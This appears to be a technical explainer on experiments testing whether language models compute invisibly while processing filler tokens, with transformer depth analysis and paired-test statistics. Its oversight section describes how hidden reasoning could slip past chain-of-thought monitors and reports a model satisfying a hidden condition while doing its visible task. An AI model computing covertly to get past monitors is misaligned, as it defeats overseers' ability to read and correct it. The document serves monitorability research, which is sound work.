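# How to test whether language models use filler tokens for hidden computation

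## What filler tokens are and how they could add computation

Filler tokens are content-free text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, placed between a question and a language model's answer. The text is the same for every question, so it gives no hint about any of them, but some recent models answer more accurately with it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave small systems of equations to DeepSeek V3, a large model with downloadable weights, and had it answer without any written working. It solved 31% of them without filler and 61% with filler. One explanation is that, while processing the filler, the model does computation that doesn't appear in the text. The design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, determines how the model could do this and how much it could compute this way.

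### How a transformer processes text

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In DeepSeek V3, each vector has 7,168 numbers and the stack has about 60 layers. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. A token's place in the text is its position, and every layer computes a new state at every position.

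The vector at a position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the vector after any layer is the original token vector plus the results of every layer so far.

A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. MLPs often retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals. Here, those facts would include an element's atomic number. Attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions, and *Sightline* (2026) uses this to trace which parts of a prompt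 influenced an output.

In attention, each position computes a query, a key and a value vector from its residual stream. The model compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted values to the stream. In these models, a position reads only from itself and earlier positions, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. New text therefore never changes the states at earlier positions, so the software can store their keys and values in a KV cache instead of computing them again. Later positions get whatever they use from earlier ones through this cache.

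A model can write out its reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought, or give an immediate answer with no written reasoning. A filler test puts filler before an immediate answer. Most models tend to explain their answers, so experimenters have to hold them to this format. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) uses few-shot examples, which are solved questions shown before the test question, each with the filler already in place. It also uses prefill, where the experimenters write the filler and the word "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Brauer and colleagues put the filler in the prompt, after the question, with five solved examples and an instruction to reply with only the number.

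### Tungsten plus carbon, with ten dots

One of the questions in *Reading Between the Dots* is "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Tungsten's atomic number is 74 and carbon's is 6, so the answer is 80. Suppose ten dots and then the label "Answer:" follow the question, and the model must produce 80 immediately.

The model can start some of the work before the dots. At "tungsten" it has already processed "the atomic number of", so it can retrieve 74 there. It can retrieve 6 only when it reaches "carbon". Without filler, it has only the last few tokens of the prompt in which to finish both retrievals and add the results.

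Ten filler dots give the model ten more positions at which to compute. The first dot enters the bottom layer as the same vector after every question. Attention then brings in information from the question, so the residual stream at this dot differs from what it would be after a question about oxygen, and the MLPs there can retrieve 74. Each later dot can read the question and all the dots before it. However, at layer 20 the tenth dot can read only what the earlier positions held on entering layer 20. If the first dot produces a result in layer 40, the other dots can use it only from layer 41 upwards.

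Each dot can do a different computation because each has a different position in the sequence. For example, one dot could retrieve 74 and another 6. The answer position then collects both numbers through attention, and its remaining layers add them.

DeepSeek V3 does seem to split the work roughly like this. Brauer and colleagues translated the residual streams at the ten dots into the nearest vocabulary tokens, layer by layer. The first number showed up most strongly at the first few dots and the second number further along. When the model got the answer right, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, both numbers were typically still there but the sum was missing. At layer 40, the share of attention that the answer position gave to the question dropped from 15.8% to 3–4%, while the dots received 13%. But 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy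 on this kind of question only from 21.1% to 24.1%.

The keys and values that a model caches at a filler token depend on the question before it, so that position can hold information about the task even if the token is only a dot. In the comments on *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a 2023 post by Sachan, one reader objected that a fixed string "cannot store any information about the in-progress task", which is true only of the token itself.

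Filler tokens also move the answer to a later position and change how attention spreads over the prompt, so the gains from filler may not all come from extra computation. Baherwani and colleagues therefore don't attribute the gains to extra computation alone.

### Parallel work and serial depth

Ten filler dots in a 60-layer model add 10 × 60 = 600 layer computations, all in parallel. They don't increase serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Serial depth stays at about 60 layers.

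To see why, let $D(p, \ell)$ be the longest chain of layer computations that ends at position $p$ after layer $\ell$. The state there depends only on states one layer down, at the same position or earlier ones, so

$$D(p, \ell) = 1 + \max_{q \le p} D(q, \ell - 1), \qquad D(q, 0) = 0,$$

which gives $D(p, \ell) = \ell$ at every position. The number of positions has dropped out. Information can move to the right, from dot to dot, but every such move also takes it up a layer, and after 60 layers there is nowhere further up to go. Ten thousand dots would run into the same ceiling.

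A chain of thought gets around this limit. When the model writes "74", a result from the last layer becomes a token, which enters the first layer at the next position and can pass through every layer again. Writing a token is the only way to return a result from the last layer to the first. In the notation above, $D(p+1, 0) = D(p, L)$ for a model with $L$ layers, so each written token can lengthen the chain by another $L$ layers. Ten written tokens allow a chain of up to 660 layers, counting the pass that produces the first of them. However, one token from DeepSeek V3's vocabulary of about 129,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers.

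The same is true when the model writes the dots itself. Kimi K2.5, another open-weights model, produced its own filler in 71% of attempts when Brauer and colleagues prompted it to. Those dots also re-enter at the first layer, but a dot that would appear whatever the question carries no result back into the model.

Counting layers is a little crude, since each layer involves many elementary steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead measure depth as the longest chain of simple operations on pairs of numbers that passes through no readable text. Extra tokens add slightly to this depth, because attention sums over all positions and a sum of $T$ numbers takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds of pairwise addition. For Google's small model Gemma 3 1B, their upper bound is $4370 + 8 \log_2 T$ steps for a text of $T$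 tokens, so going from 100 tokens to 110 adds about one step to roughly 4,400. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They calculate that in a standard transformer with 4,000 numbers per state, the depth for a billion tokens is less than twice the depth for one.

Complexity theory leads to the same conclusion more generally. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those solvable by a circuit whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that this limit still holds with filler tokens, as long as their number grows only polynomially with the input length. Problems thought to lie outside TC⁰ include composing a long series of permutations and deciding whether two points in a network are connected.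 A long enough chain of thought can solve such problems and filler can't, but filler may well let a transformer solve more of the problems inside TC⁰.

Filler can help with some step-by-step problems. With filler, DeepSeek V3 went from 31% to 61% on systems of equations in which the model takes a given value, multiplies it and adds a constant to get a second variable, then multiplies and adds again. That chain is short enough to fit into 60 layers, but the model may lack the capacity to finish each step in the few layers available for it. Sharing the work across several positions could plausibly help. The readouts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values are spread across the dots in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as the model forms them at the answer position without filler.

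The ceiling is also specific to the standard transformer design. Some newer models replace part of their attention with recurrent layers, which pass a running state from each position to the next within the same layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the longest hidden path in a recurrent network grows with the number of tokens as well as the number of layers, so each dot could add a step. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, multiplies its depth by the number of loops, with or without filler. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of model they are testing. Sheffield and colleagues note that the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than those of its predecessors. They add that some reports describe the model as looped, while OpenAI's chief scientist puts its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

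### How opinion changed

The first tests, in 2023, mostly found no benefit from filler tokens. Tamera Lanham and colleagues saw none when they replaced a commercial model's written reasoning with dots. Sachan reported in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not gain either, though GPT-4 improved strongly on some tasks and not at all on others. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to use dots on two artificial problems, which showed that the architecture can benefit from filler, but the training worked only with specially designed demonstrations. Ordinary models were still thought to get nothing from filler until December 2025, when, according to both Brauer and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began finding gains in recent large models that had not been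 trained to use it. For example, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together. Brauer's and Baherwani's groups have since found gains in more models, including several with open weights. Some large models do not benefit, and those that do benefit only on some tasks.

### Why it matters for oversight

Developers increasingly monitor their models by reading the chain of thought, or by having another model read it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this catches more misbehaviour than monitoring actions alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to expect it to work. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, and on hard enough tasks they must, because a long serial chain of reasoning has to pass through written tokens at some point.

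Even with filler, the second reason holds for tasks that need more serial steps than one forward pass can perform. But if extra positions let a model do more without writing its reasoning down, fewer tasks force it to write. Korbak and colleagues warn that harmful reasoning done entirely inside the network can leave harmless-looking text. Pfau and colleagues note that any easy text, such as a repetition of the question, could serve as filler in place of dots, so a model might use a paragraph of bland reasoning to compute something else.

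In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale. Baherwani and colleagues give a small demonstration of this concern. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition while doing its visible task as accurately as before, though they do not claim that this would get past a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

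## What the accuracy gain measures and what it can prove

A filler test counts a model's right answers with and without filler. It doesn't measure what the model computes before answering, so inferring hidden computation from a better score requires an argument, which can fail in several places.

### Uplift as a paired difference

Uplift is accuracy with filler minus accuracy on the same questions without it, all else equal. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $f_i$ be the score on question $i$ with filler and $b_i$ the score without. Over $n$ questions,

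$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - b_i) = \frac{g - l}{n},$$

where $g$ is the number of questions that go from wrong to right with filler and $l$ is the number that go from right to wrong. Questions with the same result both times cancel out. So does difficulty: a hard question is hard in both conditions, and neither condition can win by getting the easier set.

Holding all else equal is difficult. In the tests by Baherwani and colleagues, the solved examples contain filler in one condition and none in the other. Brauer and colleagues also tell the model in the instructions how many filler tokens to expect. Both therefore measure the combined effect of the filler and these other changes to the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues did check the effect of the instructions. When they deleted the hint about filler, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.8% on four-digit multiplication, compared with 80.7%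 with the hint.

### From a better score to hidden computation

People use accuracy gains to support three claims. The weakest is that filler changes the model's accuracy. A stronger claim is that the extra positions cause the change. The strongest, and the one that matters for oversight, is that the model computes something about the question at those positions and that its answer depends on the result. Each claim requires its own premises in the table below and all the premises listed above them.

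| Claim | Premise | Rival cause to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Filler changes accuracy | The difference would recur with fresh samples and fresh questions | Luck, or picking the best of many fillers |
| | Both conditions compare immediate answers to the same questions | Visible working, or discarded answers |
| The extra positions cause the change | Nothing else that came with the filler explains it | A cue in the wording, a change of answer format, a shift in how the model reads the prompt |
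| The model computes something about the question there, and the answer depends on it | What helps at the filler positions is specific to the question | A general effect that is the same for every question |
| | The answer uses it | Information that is present at the filler positions but never reaches the answer |

Discarding answers can produce an accuracy gain without any hidden computation. Some models write out their working despite instructions not to, particularly on harder problems, and experimenters discard those answers. If this happens more often with filler, the remaining questions are easier in the filler condition than in the baseline.

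Filler can also change accuracy by changing the format of the answer. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weights model from Alibaba, lists of animals or fruits as filler, its accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to about zero because it produced long outputs instead of a bare number. The filler caused this drop, but the drop is not evidence about what the model can compute. Filler that kept a model to the right format could presumably raise accuracy in the same way.

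A more awkward rival explanation is that filler tokens change the model's activations in a helpful way without holding any work on the question. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with long rows of slashes before the question, where the slashes cannot hold any work on it because the model has not yet reached it. All six improved, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on 500 competition maths problems. Some of those gains are small enough to be noise, but every model also improved on a second set. The paper attributes the gains to a shift in attention that makes the activations in the first MLP larger, and changing the activations directly, with no added tokens, produced similar gains. Models normally write out their working on these benchmarks, so the result may not carry over to immediate answers.

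In the main filler tests, filler placed before the question mostly doesn't help. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from it. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.9 points, while the same filler before the question raised it by 1.6. A general shift in activations could explain the 1.6 points but probably not the other 7.3.

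Placing filler after the question still doesn't guarantee that the model uses it to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question, and tested Qwen3-235B, another Alibaba model, on multiplication without solved examples. It scored 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. In another set of runs, the scores were 41.8%, 47.2% and 48.8%. The gain with blocked filler can't have come from computation about the question at the filler positions, because they had no access to it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that changes in attention or in the position of the answer helped instead. The result covers only one model on one task without examples, but it shows that filler can improve accuracy even when the strongest claim is false.

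The last premise is that the model uses its internal states at the filler positions to produce its answer. Baherwani and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the correct answer from those states. The probes did better with filler that helped the model than with filler that barely did. However, they note that a model may not use everything a probe can read. Brauer and colleagues copied the cached filler states from one question into the run for another, which made the first question's answer more likely. This shows that the model's answer depends on the filler states, which accuracy alone cannot show.

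### The three criteria of Baherwani and colleagues

Baherwani and colleagues use the term "invisible reasoning" for computation that affects the answer but leaves no readable trace in the text. They list three signs of it: performance improves with filler, performance depends on the filler's content, and different models do better with different fillers.

An improvement in performance supports only the weakest claim. Performance also improved in the paper's own blocked-filler test, where the model computed nothing about the question at the filler positions.

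An accuracy gain that depends on the filler's content is weak evidence of extra computation. A hundred dots and a hundred animal names provide the same number of positions, so if one helps and the other doesn't, the number of positions can't be the reason. Baherwani and colleagues make this point in an appendix. For each setting, they divide the standard deviation of the uplift across their 17 fillers by the size of the mean uplift. A low ratio, they write, fits extra computation as the cause, while a high ratio means that the particular tokens matter. In one setting with ten solved examples, all 17 fillers helped Qwen3-235B, by 2.1 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. That looks more like extra computation than most of their results do, but it also fits any other cause that all fillers share, such as moving the answer further from the question. The ratio is very high for Qwen3.5-397B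 because some fillers disrupt its answer format.

If the filler contained a hint that any reader could use, it should help every capable model. Counting was the best filler for Opus 4.5 but did nothing for Qwen3-235B with ten examples, so a hint of that kind is unlikely. But differences in how models were trained to format answers could also explain why a filler helps one model and not another. Noise could also give models different best fillers, since two models would share a best filler only about one time in 17 if all 17 fillers worked equally well.

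All three criteria can therefore hold when the model does no hidden work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues correctly say that the criteria establish a causal effect of filler on the model's internal computation, but the same is true of almost any prompt change that changes the answers. They also write that filler may act as a cue about procedure, and they don't attribute the gain to extra computation alone. Their conclusion goes further, stating that frontier models already "perform consequential computation in tokens with no semantic meaning". The three criteria would not be enough to show this without evidence from inside the model.

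### Testing a paired difference

Even the weakest claim needs a test against chance. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once without filler tokens and once with them.

| | Right with filler | Wrong with filler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without filler | 470 | 30 | 500 |
| Wrong without filler | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Total | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |

Accuracy goes from 50% to 53%, an uplift of 3 points. The standard way to test it is McNemar's test, which ignores the 910 questions whose result stayed the same. If filler made no difference, each of the 90 changed answers would be equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. Ninety tosses give 45 heads on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{90}/2 \approx 4.7$, so 60 is about 3.2 standard deviations too many. McNemar's statistic is the square of that number:

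$$\chi^2 = \frac{(g-l)^2}{g+l} = \frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30} = 10.$$

If filler had no effect, a split at least this uneven would turn up about once in 600 tests (p ≈ 0.002).

Two refinements are common. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and gives 9.3 in the example. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) calculates the coin-toss probability exactly, which is safer when few answers change. Both give p of about 0.002.

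An unpaired test treats the two accuracies as if they came from different questions. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.53 \times 0.47}{1000}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points},$$

so $z = 3/2.2 \approx 1.3$ and p is about 0.18. The same data now look like noise, because the unpaired test allows for one set of questions being easier than the other, which cannot happen when they are the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired version wherever possible, for comparing prompts as well as models. The paired standard error is

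$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-U)^2}, \qquad d_i = f_i - b_i,$$

or 0.94 points in the example. The 95% interval for the uplift then runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points, whereas the unpaired interval runs from −1.4 to 7.4.

The paired calculation requires knowing how many answers changed, which published accuracies don't show. The published error margins also need checking. Baherwani and colleagues describe theirs as 95% intervals, but the margins in their main comparison of models match a single standard error. For Opus 4.5, which scored 71.8% on 1,000 problems, they give a margin of 1.4 points, while a 95% interval would be plus or minus 2.8 points.

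### Net gain and gross changes

With 50 dots, DeepSeek V3's accuracy at adding two atomic numbers rose by only 3 points. Brauer and colleagues argue that the small net gain understates the effect, because 135 of 1,500 answers (9%) changed from wrong to right with counting as the filler. They report a McNemar p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which implies that about 83 answers changed from right to wrong, so the net gain from counting was around 3.4 points.

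If the model samples its answers, it may have solved some of the 135 questions by chance rather than because of filler, since some answers will change between two runs of the same prompt. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two identical runs would then disagree on a third of them, so out of 1,000 questions, about 167 would go from wrong to right and about as many from right to wrong. DeepSeek V3 changed fewer answers, about 15%, but without a second run of the baseline it's impossible to tell how many of the 135 would have changed anyway.

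The total number of changed answers also determines how convincing a net gain is. If the invented example had 333 changed answers instead of 90, with the same net gain of 30, McNemar's statistic would be 900/333 ≈ 2.7 and p would be 0.10. So a filler study should publish how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) does this for every method it tests for making multiple-choice answers less sensitive to the order of the options. Running the baseline twice and publishing the same two counts for that pair of runs would show how many answers change by chance alone.

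McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent. The 1,500 questions in Brauer and colleagues' test combine only about 90 elements, so each element appears in about 33 questions. If filler helps the model with tungsten, it may help on every question that includes tungsten. For related questions, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which he found were three times as large as ordinary ones on one reading test. The reported p-value may therefore be too small, but working out by how much would require the results for each question.

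### Noise from sampled answers

Baherwani and colleagues sample at temperature 1, which means the model picks each token at random according to its own predicted probabilities. It can therefore get the same question right in one run and wrong in another. One of their tables has four entries for what appears to be the same condition, Qwen3-235B on multiplication with counting filler and no solved examples, with scores of 47.2%, 48.7%, 50.4% and 50.8%. They don't explain the spread, but the standard error of a single run of 1,000 problems is about 1.6 points, so chance could account for it.

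Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the particular set of questions used. Pairing removes much of the data noise but not the prediction noise, because the two runs draw their answers separately. Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons, especially at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. Those comparisons were between pairs of models. A filler test compares a model with itself, so the two conditions should agree even more closely on which questions are hard, and prediction noise probably dominates.

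Asking each question $K$ times in both conditions and averaging the scores divides the prediction part of the variance by $K$. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired comparison with one answer each. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaged scores are fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies, but the paired standard error still works with $f_i$ and $b_i$ as averages. The sample size is still the number of questions, $n$. Miller warns against treating all $Kn$ answers as independent, since repeated answers to one question give little information about other questions.

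When the model answers immediately and its software provides token probabilities, the experimenter can use the probability of the right answer as the score. This is better than repeated sampling because it removes prediction noise completely. For an answer of several tokens, the score is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so the experimenter has to sample repeatedly instead.

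Miller advises against reducing variance by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick its most likely token, unless the experimenter wants to study the model at that temperature. In one of Miller's examples, this setting triples the variance that resampling cannot remove. It also changes what a filler test measures. Suppose filler raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 40% while a wrong answer stays at 45%. At temperature 0 the model is wrong both times, so the test does not show the gain. On another question, a rise from 49% to 51% could change the model's answer from wrong to right.

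Sampling noise also affects how many questions a test needs. An experimenter needs about 780 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 3 points at the 5% significance level if 9% of answers change between conditions. If a third of answers change, as in Miller's example, the experimenter needs about 2,900.

### Picking the best of many fillers

Suppose an experimenter tests 17 fillers, none of which has any effect, and reports the best result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the average maximum of independent draws from a standard normal distribution as 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16, so for 17 it is about 1.8. The best of the 17 fillers will therefore score about 1.8 standard errors above zero on average. With 1,000 questions and 90 changed answers, that is an apparent gain of 1.7 points. The chance that at least one of the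 17 shows a "significant" gain at the usual threshold is about 35%.

Real comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same baseline run and so share its error. Hu and Tang's model covers this case. If the baseline contributes half of the noise in each difference, the expected maximum falls to about 1.3 standard errors. But if the baseline comes out a point too low by chance, all 17 uplifts are a point too high. The fact that all 17 fillers helped Qwen3-235B is therefore much weaker evidence than 17 separate successes would be, so a second run of the baseline would be more useful than testing an eighteenth filler.

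Experimenters vary more than the type of filler. In their appendix, Baherwani and colleagues report results for 17 fillers in 13 combinations of filler count and number of examples, for a total of 221 comparisons. If filler had no effect, about 11 of these would still pass p < 0.05 by chance. The researchers are aware of this and give more weight to effects that recur across settings than to any single result.

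The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 17 fillers, the threshold becomes 0.05/17 ≈ 0.003, and the invented example, with p of about 0.002, would still pass. Holm's version is a little less strict: it applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, 0.05/16 to the next, and so on until one fails. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair looked different in 19% of simulations without a correction and in 4% with Bonferroni. On real data from six models, two of the five significant differences were no longer significant after correction.

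The largest filler gains easily remain significant after correction for multiple tests. In their main comparison, Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models the same counting filler on two tasks, which makes 26 tests with no selection among fillers. Among the models that allowed prefill, six gains pass a Bonferroni threshold for 26 tests, even in an unpaired test. These include Opus 4.5's gains of 10.0 and 11.2 points and Gemini 3 Flash's gain of 10.7 points on arithmetic. Sonnet 4.5's gain of 4.8 points on multiplication does not pass, although it might well do so in a paired test.

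A stricter threshold guards against false positives, but it doesn't correct an inflated estimate. The best of 17 fillers may help, but part of its score may still be luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on public leaderboards by choosing the top model on half of the tasks and scoring it again on the other half. The winner's first score was off by 2.4 points on average, which is as large as many of the gains reported for filler.

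The remedy is to choose the filler on one set of questions and measure its uplift on another. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, a study of automatic searches for better prompts, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish which candidate looked best on the questions used for the search from how well that candidate will do on new ones. Where questions are scarce, they split them many times into a part for choosing and a part for scoring, and average the results. McNemar's test also requires this separation, because, as Hu and Tang note, its error rate holds for one fixed candidate on fresh questions, but not when the best candidate was chosen on the same questions.

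The fresh set must also be large. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, which is more than most filler gains. A program can generate as many new multiplication problems as a filler experiment needs, so an experimenter who has chosen a filler on 1,000 problems can generate several thousand more, run both the filler and the baseline on them, and report the uplift on the new problems.

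## Keeping visible reasoning out of the answer

A prompt that asks for filler also gives the model room to write out its reasoning, which can invalidate the test. For example, the model might output a row of dots, then "74 plus 6 is 80", then "Answer: 80". If the scoring program reads only the number after "Answer:", it counts this as a correct answer with filler, and visible reasoning could be mistaken for hidden computation.

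Discarding such outputs leaves mostly easy questions, so it's better to stop the model from writing its working in the first place.

### How to force an immediate answer

The simplest defence is to tell the model to answer immediately with just the number, as Baherwani and colleagues do. Brauer and colleagues use almost the same words. Some models write out reasoning anyway. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues told two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 not to reason. The version trained to think at length still wrote about 575 reasoning tokens on average. The ordinary version wrote about 24, which is enough for a line of arithmetic.

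Many recent models reason in a separate block before the reply, and their interfaces often have a switch that turns this off. Baherwani and colleagues used the switch on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The switch affects only the separate block, and in one arithmetic run Claude Opus 4.5 still wrote out its working in the reply in 61% of outputs. Experimenters also can't see how a provider runs a model. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication when Baherwani and colleagues ran it themselves and 99.3% on the same problems through OpenRouter. They don't explain the gap, but it means both conditions have to use the same deployment.

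With an open-weights model, the experimenter can start the reply with an empty reasoning block, so that the model continues as if it had finished thinking. Brauer and colleagues did this with Kimi K2.5. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) instead put a short sentence in the block, such as "I will answer directly." The model can still write its working after the block, which would count as leaked reasoning in a filler test. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), models that skipped the thinking stage still wrote out solutions. Given enough attempts per question, they did as well as or better than the same models with thinking.

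Experimenters therefore often write the start of the answer too. *The First Impression Problem* closes the reasoning block and adds "Answer:" or "The answer is:". *Reasoning Theater* (2026) closes it and opens a data field named "answer", up to the opening quotation mark, so that the next token should be the answer. These words have their full effect only in the model's reply. Brauer and colleagues put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message, where it only suggests a format. A model can still write out its reasoning after a label in its reply, but when Baherwani and colleagues prefilled the label for Opus 4.5, only 0.3% of outputs contained reasoning.

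A cap on output length prevents long visible reasoning, but the model can still write out short steps. The product of two four-digit numbers has up to eight digits, and Qwen3-235B writes each digit as a separate token, so the cap must allow at least eight tokens. A step such as "74+6=80" takes only seven. The model may also start to explain instead of answering immediately. The cap then cuts it off before it reaches an answer, and the experimenter has to decide how to score that output.

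Some interfaces can instead force the reply into a fixed form, such as a single whole number, which leaves no room for working. Ward, Gould and Woodruff (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, used such constraints and prompts written for each benchmark on 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. They warn that forced short answers may be unfamiliar to reasoning models and lower their scores. In a filler test, this could inflate uplift if the forced format lowers baseline scores more than scores in the filler condition.

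Whichever method the experimenter chooses, a program should check every output and reject any that contains more than the expected filler and a bare answer. If a provider hides the reasoning text, the number of tokens it charges for may still reveal that the model reasoned. The experimenter should report how many outputs were rejected in each condition, because the numbers can differ greatly.

### How discarding outputs can create a gain

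Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, which the model answers correctly 80% of the time, and 500 hard ones, which it answers correctly 20% of the time. Filler doesn't affect its immediate answers, but it makes the model reason aloud on 30% of the easy questions and 90% of the hard ones. The experimenter discards the outputs that contain this reasoning.

| | Questions | Right without filler | Kept with filler | Right among those kept |
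|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 400 | 350 | 280 |
| Hard | 500 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 400 | 290 (72.5%) |

The model's accuracy seems to improve by 22.5 points, but only because the share of easy questions has risen from a half to seven eighths.

The size of this selection effect follows a simple formula. Let $a_i$ be the chance that an immediate answer to question $i$ is right and $k_i$ the chance that the experimenter keeps the output. The expected accuracy among the kept outputs is then approximately

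$$\frac{\sum_i k_i a_i}{\sum_i k_i} = \bar{a} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(k, a)}{\bar{k}},$$

where the bars are averages over all questions. In the example, the covariance is 0.09 and the average chance of keeping an output is 0.4, which gives the extra 0.225. If the model reasoned aloud equally often on easy and hard questions, the covariance would be zero and discarding outputs would do no harm except to shrink the sample.

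The same 1,000 outputs give very different results depending on how the experimenter treats the 600 that contain reasoning. Suppose 95% of those 600 end in the right answer.

| Treatment of outputs with reasoning | Without filler | With filler | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them like any other | 50% | 86% | +36 |
| Discard them | 50% | 72.5% | +22.5 |
| Count them as wrong | 50% | 29% | −21 |
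| Compare only questions kept in both conditions | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0 |

Counting outputs with visible reasoning as wrong is cautious when the model breaks the format more often with filler, because a gain that remains under this rule is hard to explain by selection. But if the model reasons aloud more often without filler, the rule lowers the baseline and creates a spurious gain. The resulting score also depends on whether the model follows the format, as well as on its ability, which is why filler appears to do harm in the table.

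Only the last row gives the correct answer, because pairing the questions cancels out differences in their difficulty. But 350 of the 400 remaining questions are easy, so the test provides little evidence about the hard ones, where the model may gain more from filler.

Repeated sampling can recover some of the hard questions. If the model answers a hard question immediately one time in ten, the experimenter will need about ten attempts, on average, to get one usable answer. When the filler is fixed text, the model processes the same prompt each time, so an answer from the tenth attempt is as good as one from the first. If every question had one usable answer in each condition, the example would show 50% for both. Repeated sampling can't recover questions on which the model always reasons aloud, so the experimenter has to drop those from both conditions.

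### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Baherwani and colleagues ran into this problem with two Claude models on arithmetic problems that each nest five to seven operations. They asked the models to write the numbers from 1 to 100 before answering and discarded the outputs that contained reasoning. They then tried two remedies, doubling the number of solved examples and prefilling the response with the filler and "Answer:".

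| Model | Set-up | Outputs with reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Model writes 1–100 | 61.1% | 67.4% |
| | Twice as many examples | 0.2% | 58.3% |
| | Prefilled 1–100 | 0.3% | 57.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Model writes 1–100 | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| | Twice as many examples | 68.2% | 80.8% |
| | Prefilled 1–100 | Not possible | Not possible |

The accuracies appear to cover only the outputs without reasoning, because the 67.4% has a margin of 2.4 points. That is the standard error for about 390 answers, and 39% of 1,000 outputs had no reasoning.

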